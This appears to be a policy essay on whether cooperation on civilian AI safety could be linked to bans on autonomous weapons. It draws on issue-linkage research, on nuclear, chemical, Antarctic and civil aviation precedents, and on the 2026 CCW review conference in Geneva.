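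Tying an environmental agreement to a trade deal is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with trade, and when a country could otherwise stay out of the environmental agreement and still enjoy the cleaner air. The tie-in discourages this free riding because a country that stays out also loses the trade deal. But when complying with the environmental rules is expensive and there is little opportunity to free ride, a tie-in can do harm. A country may then prefer to stay out of both agreements, so that one that would have held without the tie-in fails.

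If we substitute civilian AI for trade and weapons for pollution, linking the two issues looks promising only for states that care much more about civilian cooperation than about their weapons. That probably describes many small countries, but probably not the United States or Russia, which both voted against even a non-binding resolution on military AI in 2025. If states had to accept both agreements or neither, those two would have a reason to leave the civilian talks as well.

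A milder version would leave the two agreements separate but penalise states that stay out of one. Vaaßen describes William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would cut emissions and tax imports from non-members. Nordhaus calculated that even small trade penalties could sustain a large and effective club, and that no effective club was stable without penalties. Members of an AI testing network could similarly refuse to share results with countries that reject a weapons ban. But unlike an import tax, which falls on the outsider's exports, withholding a safety warning could harm people everywhere by leaving a dangerous model running.

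The scope clauses in UN texts on AI don't stop governments from privately trading concessions on civilian AI for concessions on military AI. Conconi gives an example from the 1980s, when Canada and the United States negotiated changes to patent rules and energy pricing at the same time as their free trade agreement, though not as part of it. Diplomats could link civilian and military AI in the same way without mentioning the link in either text, which would also make it hard for outsiders to confirm.

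### What happened when states offered trade for alliances

Until recently there was little direct evidence that linkage works. Researchers had mostly studied signed treaties, but they also needed to study failed talks to know whether an offer made a difference. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied both for European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. He took the successes from a database of alliance treaties and the failures from diplomatic histories, then identified the talks in which one side had also offered trade cooperation. States usually negotiated trade and alliances separately, so an offer that combined them was probably deliberate.

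Poast paired negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that didn't, and compared how often each kind succeeded. A trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have missed some offers in talks that failed, which would make the offers look more successful than they were. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect the data could support was 23 points.

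This effect is large but rests on few cases. The full dataset, which begins in 1815, contains 308 negotiations, of which 127 failed. Only 20 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of the offers concerned trade. Pairing can also account only for differences that the researcher measured. If governments offered trade mainly to partners they already expected to sign, some of the apparent effect came from existing good relations rather than from the offer.

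From 1815 to 1859, by contrast, a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample is too small to give this number much weight. In 1816, for example, Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain wanted Spain to open those colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused. Free trade became a normal part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860. Whether the same kind of offer succeeds can change over time, depending on whether the other side wants it.

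Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, also examined whether alliances lasted. It looked at buffer states, which are risky allies because they lie between two recently warring rivals. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies less often broke the terms opportunistically. Enforcement linkage would predict this, since an ally that abandoned its partner would also have put the trade at risk.

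The dissertation suggests that linking one issue to another should be useful in nearly any context, but weapon bans are a hard test of that claim. Allies want each other to be strong, while a ban requires rivals to give up weapons they might need against each other. An offer on civilian AI safety would therefore have to be worth much more than an offer between allies.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union and argued that linkage helps overcome domestic opposition. Farmers may block a deal that covers only farming, but a wider deal gives other industries a reason to oppose them. Davis adds that international institutions make the link more believable. Her measure of linkage is less direct than Poast's because it came from the setting of the talks rather than from recorded offers. Still, an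 AI company that stood to lose foreign customers over its government's drones would have a similar reason to lobby the defence ministry.

### Cooperation that spreads without a bargain

Some political scientists think cooperation can spread from one issue to another even if governments don't trade concessions. In the 1950s, Ernst Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries placed these industries under a common authority. He argued that cooperation in one area creates problems that governments can solve only by cooperating in another, a process he called spillover. For instance, a common market in coal works badly if countries charge different rail rates for foreign coal, so companies and officials press for common rules on transport too.

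Agreement on civilian AI could spread to military AI through products that both sectors use. If civilian developers agree on how to test an image-recognition model, a defence ministry that buys the model may find it easier to adopt their test than to invent another. Its allies may then expect the ministry to run the same test before they let its drones fly beside their own troops. After enough steps like this, officials might get used to other countries having a say in how they use AI in war.

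Europe's history shows where this process can stop. In 1954, two years after the coal and steel community began work, the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have merged the armies of the same six countries. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann later argued that governments let cooperation spread in economic matters but guard their control of defence and foreign policy. Haas himself became more doubtful. In 1976 he wrote that the old habit of small steps seemed to be competing with a new approach, in which governments linked issues to avoid piecemeal solutions. He thought the new approach was unlikely to lead to any final set of institutions.

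Haas's son, Peter Haas, put more weight on experts. He called a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem, and whom governments trust to advise on it, an "epistemic community." His main example was the cleanup of the Mediterranean, where marine scientists and ecologists persuaded rival governments to limit pollution. The countries where these experts gained the most influence became the strongest supporters of the cleanup plan. Fearon also lists the cleanup, along with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, as a case in which new ideas or firmer scientific agreement may have shown leaders what they could gain from cooperating. According to a review on the website E-International Relations, researchers had found by the 1990s that such communities played a powerful role in several fields, including the environment.

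AI safety has a community of this kind. Its members test models, publish together and advise governments, and some take part in unofficial meetings between the United States and China. But a better targeting system gives one side a military advantage, whereas cleaning up a polluted sea benefits everyone on its shores and gives no navy an advantage. An expert who explains clearly how well a targeting system works may make a general want it more. Governments also choose which experts to trust, and a defence ministry can listen to its own engineers, who may know as much as the civilian scientists and disagree with them about whether a machine can comply with the laws of war.

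Even a persuasive community does not solve Fearon's bargaining problem, because states that agree on the danger can still disagree about who should give up what. If ideas were spreading by themselves, we should see defence ministries adopting civilian limits without receiving anything in exchange. The clearest sign of this so far is the UN's use of the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" for both civilian and military AI, but that did not commit any state to give up a weapon.

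### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have tried to link the two subjects directly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. It calls for limits that are clear enough to verify and have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

The Call suggests some limits but doesn't prescribe which ones governments should adopt. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI Safeguards by 2026* reports that the suggestions include bans on lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that copy themselves, and AI in nuclear command and warfare. The Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines* adds examples such as mass surveillance, bioweapon design, social scoring (in which authorities rate citizens' behaviour), AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and impersonation.

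According to the same article, a red line can prohibit either something an AI system does or something people do with it. This difference affects how far agreement on civilian safety can carry over to military bans. Developers can test whether a model copies itself, and such tests are already part of civilian safety norms. But tests can't stop an army from putting a model that passes them in a drone, so a ban on autonomous weapons has to bind the army. The Call's wording mostly concerns developers, since it would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds and build on companies' voluntary commitments.

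More than 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the call for AI red lines at its launch. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, the signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Two former presidents, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, also backed it, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, The Future Society and France's Center for AI Safety coordinated the campaign.

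Bengio shows how an expert can connect subjects that governments keep separate. As co-chair of the UN's scientific panel he is not allowed to study military AI, but as a signatory he can support the Call, which suggests banning some of it. This is closer to Peter Haas's idea than to a bargain, because the Call offers governments nothing in return for giving up a weapon, and its backers have little to offer. They have listed several dangers together in the hope that concern about some will build support for action on the rest. Ernst Haas's complaint about the Law of the Sea applies fairly well here, because weapons, fake voices and social scoring all involve AI, but a government can easily ban one and keep another.

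Some officials have since asked for similar measures, though it isn't clear that the Call influenced them. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). These proposals would strengthen civilian norms but would not ban any weapon.

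President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed putting AI under what he called a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the terms of the earlier examples, the American government counts such a framework as a loss. Other states therefore can't offer it in exchange for American support for a weapons ban, and a package containing both would ask the United States to make two concessions. They would need to find a civilian benefit that the United States does want.

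Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The kind of crisis would probably affect which rules governments agreed on. An accident with a civilian model might lead to strict rules on testing but none on drones, while a massacre by autonomous weapons would make military AI the first priority.

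On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the Call's deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres had asked for a new agreement on safeguards. Even if governments meet his timetable, they could miss the Call's deadline by almost a year.

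## Has peaceful cooperation on a technology led to military bans before?

Peaceful cooperation came before a few military bans, but each time something else also helped, such as a disaster or the armed forces' lack of interest in the weapon. To judge a case, we need to know whether the civilian cooperation came first, how it contributed to the ban, and what else could explain the result. Antarctica and civil aviation offer the best evidence that civilian cooperation can help bring about a military ban. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties are closer to bargains, in which governments renounced a weapon and kept their access to the peaceful technology. There is also evidence that civilian nuclear help made weapons easier to build.

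### Antarctica after the International Geophysical Year

From July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from more than 60 countries studied the Earth together in the International Geophysical Year programme. Twelve of those countries worked in Antarctica. Seven governments claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The scientists could work across the claimed territories because the governments had informally agreed that research during the programme would not affect any country's claim.

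In 1958 the United States invited eleven other countries to negotiate a treaty on Antarctica. The conference text in the National Archives of Australia, *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), is dated 1 December 1959 and lists the same twelve governments. Article I allows only peaceful uses of the continent and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may still go there to support research. The treaty also bans nuclear explosions and lets the main parties send observers to any station at any time.

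The civilian programme came first, and the negotiators acknowledged their debt to it in the treaty's preamble. In the text the United Nations published, the preamble calls for cooperation to continue "as applied during the International Geophysical Year". The programme had also given them a solution to their hardest problem, an informal truce over territory. They made that truce legally binding, so no government had to abandon its claim in order to sign. The civilian cooperation carried over into the treaty through trust and habit, and through a tested rule that diplomats could copy.

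But diplomats had been looking for a settlement before the scientists arrived. In 1948 the United States had suggested international administration, and Chile had proposed freezing the territorial claims. Armed forces also had little to lose from a ban. Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay in 1952, so conflict was possible, but no country's security depended on a military base in Antarctica. The Soviet Union and the United States could each agree not to build one if the other agreed too.

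The two superpowers had also promised to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, and in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. Scientists everywhere tracked the satellite, while the two governments built missiles faster than before. Scientific cooperation preceded a military ban in Antarctica, which the armed forces hardly needed, but it did not stop the two governments from acquiring missiles they badly wanted.

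### How a civil aviation body limited the use of weapons

Fifty-two states adopted the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, in 1944. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", meaning those in military, customs and police service. This exclusion resembles the scope clauses in the UN's texts on AI, but governments that write rules for their own state aircraft must still have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. The civilian treaty therefore placed a small duty on armed forces from the start.

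The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders* (Augustin, 1998) describes ICAO's slow progress towards a limit on military force. Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955. Three years later, ICAO's Secretary General advised that international rules were needed to protect civil aircraft near borders, but its council chose not to send the matter to its legal committee. In 1973, after Israel shot down a Libyan airliner, France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom proposed an amendment to the convention, but it did not win the necessary two-thirds of the votes. Augustin concludes that governments did not yet think the problem serious enough.

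They changed their minds after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983, killing 269 people. ICAO called a special assembly, which in May 1984 unanimously adopted the new Article 3 bis, in which governments recognise that states must not fire weapons at civil aircraft in flight. Even the Soviet delegation applauded, according to The Press' *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* (1984).

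The timing suggests that the disaster mattered more than existing cooperation. Governments had cooperated on civil aviation for almost forty years and had twice declined to act. Still, the civilian body made it easier to act once they wanted to, because it already had members, lawyers and a procedure for amending the convention. Adopting an amendment took only a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it, whereas the CCW decides by consensus and one objection is enough to stop a proposal.

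ICAO's civilian safety rules also gave diplomats the crucial word for a legal limit on air forces. Early drafts prohibited the use of "force", but some delegates worried that this would outlaw interception itself, since a fighter that makes an intruder turn or land is using a kind of force. Jamaica's delegate pointed out that ICAO's existing guidance for pilots called for intercepting aircraft to refrain from using "weapons", and the assembly chose that word instead.

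Governments concerned about their borders demanded something in return. The article confirms that a state may order an intruding aircraft to land, and it requires other states to make their airlines obey. Poland, with Soviet support, also wanted every government to take measures to prevent its aircraft from straying. The British delegation replied that even the best equipment couldn't guarantee that aircraft would never stray, and that the Polish wording might be read as permission to use force. On the last day, delegates agreed on a compromise, based on a Ghanaian text, that requires states to prohibit only the deliberate misuse of their civil aircraft.

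The delegates also argued about definitions, much as the CCW's experts do. Jamaica suggested protecting aircraft "engaged in civil aviation", so that a civil plane on a military mission would lose its protection. Kenya and Australia objected that a government could then shoot down an airliner and claim that it had been spying. The assembly kept the simpler phrase "civil aircraft".

Article 3 bis required little of armed forces. Many delegations, including the British, thought that international law already prohibited attacks on civil aircraft except in self-defence, and the article does not change governments' rights under the UN Charter. It restricts what pilots may shoot at but does not require states to give up any fighters or missiles. Governments were nevertheless slow to ratify the 1984 amendment, which took effect on 1 October 1998, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an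 Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984).

The attacks have not stopped. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and ICAO's council deplored the incident as an accident but did not condemn it. Augustin argues that politics influenced the council's response to each shooting at least as much as technical facts did. The council was bolder in May 2025, when it found that Russia had violated international air law when a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014. ICAO can find that a state broke the rule, but it can't force states to follow it. In a 2026 statement, it warned of a growing risk that armed forces would target civil aircraft or catch them in crossfire.

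### The nuclear bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment and knowledge. The ban does not cover the treaty's most powerful members, the five states that had already tested a bomb, which kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament.

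Civilian nuclear cooperation contributed to military restrictions through a planned exchange, in which suppliers offered technology in return for safeguards. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 American government report arguing that leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help the United States win acceptance for safeguards. Suppliers later used the exchange to enforce safeguards. In 1978 the United States began to refuse nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export rules of the main sellers, did the same in 1992.

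This works because few countries can run a nuclear industry alone. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the suppliers' group. A government that secretly built a bomb risked losing the fuel for its power stations. This kind of enforcement linkage depends on a civilian benefit that suppliers can withhold.

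Military interests may explain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) better than civilian benefits do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international organisation take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Both schemes offered peaceful uses of atomic energy, so that offer alone can't explain why only the NPT succeeded.

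The bargain also gave the IAEA the conflicting jobs of helping countries develop nuclear power and trying to catch those that divert material to weapons. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that it is unclear which job should come first, and that the conflict sometimes slows the adoption of better inspection tools.

### Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

India's first nuclear test shows that peaceful cooperation can help a country build a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a device it exploded in May 1974, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had never joined the NPT, so no treaty barred it from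 building a bomb. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon afterwards.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined whether India was part of a wider pattern. He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that help that looks innocuous gives a country skills and equipment that make a bomb cheaper, so its leaders may be tempted to build one if they later face a threat.

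Iran is a partial example. The United States helped its civilian nuclear programme until the 1979 revolution. According to a guest post by Fuhrmann for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran secretly experimented from 1988 to 1992 with extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied technical help from the IAEA, which is more widely available than help from any one country. According to Miller's review of this research, countries were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they received the agency's help with the fuel cycle, the steps from making reactor fuel to reprocessing it. This is awkward for the nuclear bargain, because such help is part of what countries receive for giving up nuclear weapons.

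These results are hard to interpret because countries don't receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Suppliers also choose their customers. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book, they use nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, weaken adversaries and secure oil. Some of the countries they help may therefore be in dangerous regions and want weapons for that reason.

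Four scholars debated Fuhrmann's findings with him in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, and he too found a link with the spread of nuclear weapons. If most of the danger comes from sensitive assistance, suppliers could restrict it and share the rest fairly safely, but if Fuhrmann is right, no category of assistance is safe.

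Miller instead asked whether countries that produce nuclear electricity are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He used a record of every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 and found that the answer depended on whether he counted reactors still under construction.

| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Without one | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
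|---|---|---|---|
| A working power reactor | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.70 |
| A power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 0.10 |

The second comparison may look alarming partly because richer and more industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons than countries without them, and chance could easily explain the difference. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In nine versions of the analysis, he found no statistically clear effect of nuclear energy in either direction.

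He also counted how many weapons programmes succeeded. Among countries that sought the bomb, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes acquired it, compared with three of the eight without them. North Korea is a doubtful case, and counting it among the countries with energy programmes would change these figures to five of ten and two of seven. There are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

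Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which India used to make plutonium and Iran used for experiments. His results are reassuring about power stations, but much less so about teaching scientists or sharing laboratory equipment, which are closer to what AI testing institutes do.

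Miller argues that civilian programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but also attract spies and inspectors and give a country more to lose from sanctions. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired uranium enrichment technology largely unnoticed, partly because American intelligence expected it to need a large foreign reactor. On this view, peaceful cooperation restrained countries because suppliers, worried about the bomb, attached conditions to it. Miller therefore describes the fear that nuclear energy would spread weapons as partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

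Hymans (2011) argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build nuclear weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, which received civilian nuclear help and considered building a bomb but never came close. A single case can show that this effect is possible, but not how common it is.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The ban on using chemical weapons came long before cooperation with the civilian chemical industry. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use poison gas or germs in war, though many kept the right to retaliate with these weapons and went on making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, also forbids making and keeping chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks.

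Companies helped make the later treaty workable. Inspectors would have to enter private plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. For instance, thiodiglycol goes into ink and dyes, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. During the 1980s, industry associations advised negotiators on how to inspect a plant without exposing its trade secrets, and several governments held practice inspections. In 1989, officials and company representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and preferred one set of rules to different controls in each country.

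The treaty's definition solved the problem of dual-use chemicals. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory may therefore store thiodiglycol to make ink, but not far more than it could use. Police may use tear gas to control a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Because the rule doesn't depend on a fixed list, it also covers toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet.

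Trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the treaty. From 2000, members could no longer trade certain chemicals with nonmembers. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American chemical companies lobbied for it, partly because they would otherwise have lost exports. Davis found similar domestic pressure in farm trade negotiations.

Other causes of the chemical weapons ban were at least as important. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and its gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed thousands of civilians. The Cold War was also ending, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The chemical industry's role therefore better explains how governments could check compliance with a ban than why they wanted one.

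The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar definition based on purpose, and Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. But the convention did not result from earlier civilian cooperation. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before he negotiated the treaty. His advisers had told him that they were unreliable and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary.

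The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, whose official status as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation helped conceal the work.

Governments began to negotiate a protocol on inspections in 1995. Several developing countries used Article X to demand an end to Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments wanted to keep. The promise of peaceful exchange thus gave negotiators another dispute to settle, a danger Sebenius described in adding issues to a negotiation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed that year. The United States argued that inspections would miss cheats but expose commercial secrets and defensive research. American drug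 companies had also opposed routine inspections, whereas chemical companies had helped design the inspections for their own industry.

### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

Of these technologies, researchers most often compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses, began with scientific breakthroughs and could do enormous harm. But AI is software, it develops faster, and private companies dominate it. Governments also disagree about AI's risks, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 made the danger of nuclear weapons clear.

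Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can still be useful because it gives researchers precise terms such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan illustrates the last two uses. It shows that rivals will reject a scheme that seems to preserve one country's lead, and that governments once seriously considered giving up a powerful technology. This argument supports learning from nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect that a bargain that worked for reactors would work for AI.

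The review also says little directly about military bans. Hatz left out works that simply argue for extending existing law to AI weapons. Many of the arms control works she included express doubt that broad bans could succeed and recommend limits on specific, well-defined capabilities.

The nuclear bargain depended on scarce fuel that suppliers could cut off. But once a developer releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, any army can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Advanced chips are more like uranium because few companies make them, and several works in the review propose controlling them. Still, a country that lost access to new chips could keep using the ones it had, while a reactor eventually stops without new fuel.

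In one of the studies in the review, Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Testing advanced AI models is complex in the same way, so the United States and China could warn each other about an accident more easily than they could examine each other's models.

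The Antarctic Treaty is the least similar precedent for AI. It kept armed forces out of a place where they had hardly begun to operate, whereas they already use AI for intelligence and targeting. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on a military use that no country has yet adopted or much wants.

Article 3 bis is more relevant because it came from a civilian body whose founding treaty excluded military aircraft. But it protects civilians from weapons in general and doesn't ban any weapon. A comparable AI rule might forbid armed forces from sabotaging the civilian models that run hospitals or power grids. Governments could adopt such a rule in a civilian forum and still build drones that choose their own targets.

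The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the most useful definition, which is based on intended purpose. Negotiators could likewise prohibit AI intended for a forbidden purpose without banning the underlying model. However, the chemical rule also depends on quantity. Inspectors can weigh nerve agent, and a ton of it has no peaceful use. Quantity is a poor test for AI because a country needs only one copy of a vision model to equip any number of drones, and that copy may look exactly like the one in a delivery robot.

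In biology, too, a small laboratory can work on a vaccine or a weapon with much the same equipment. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons when their armed forces thought them of little use, and even then couldn't agree on how to verify compliance. They would have the same trouble verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, but many armed forces want these weapons.

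## Do the states that agree on civilian AI safety also support a ban on autonomous weapons?

States that agree on civilian AI safety often do not support a ban on autonomous weapons. Israel and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and both opposed a binding rule on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Pakistan did not sign the declaration, but it has called for a ban on these weapons since 2013. A government's position on weapons seems to depend more on what it expects to gain or lose militarily than on its record in civilian AI.

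### How the talks reached the 2026 conference

The parties to the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and the current group of experts began work three years later. By 2019 the experts had agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (the group's report, quoted by Bruun and colleagues). From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as governments commented on it. The draft covered the definition of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other safeguards, and accountability.

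The experts could draft all this without deciding whether it would be legally binding. That kept opponents of a treaty in the talks but put off the main disagreement. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties, including Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Even they did not specify whether the result should be binding. A year later more than 70 states accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

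The experts finished their work in early September 2026. AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the two governments heavily watered down the experts' report. The parties therefore arrived at their November conference with a shared definition but no agreement on what to do with it.

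They were also behind schedule. In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, notes that Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). That evening, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia had held up the agenda with a dispute over observers' rights. Observers at such meetings include the Red Cross, campaigners and states outside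 the convention.

Most parties supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW that binds the states that accept it. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to the legal news service Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group and wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

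The United States proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The summary also reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the proposal and said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

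Løvold followed the changes in wording over the last two days. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that someone has not accepted. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have continued the talks the experts had been holding since 2024. Another was to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments", which could mean a voluntary declaration. Delegates had also qualified the purpose of the new text, so that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

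On Friday afternoon a compromise text proposed a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. Overnight the majority made further concessions, changing the proposal to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

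At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia still rejected it, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, though some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

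The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ambassador's view has some merit, because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument, but the experts could fulfil the new one with a document that forbids nothing.

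Observers disagree about how responsible the United States was for this. Løvold blames both governments in his title and thinks both got what they wanted. The diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, though it remained reluctant to accept a treaty. Russia's obstruction also meant the Americans did not have to block the final text themselves, so it is hard to tell how far they would have gone.

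### What the consensus rule did

Under the two-thirds rule that ICAO used to protect civil aircraft, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties could have opened negotiations. With a count of 98, the proposal would probably have passed. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the majority could only offer concessions to the governments that objected, and those governments could wait for further concessions.

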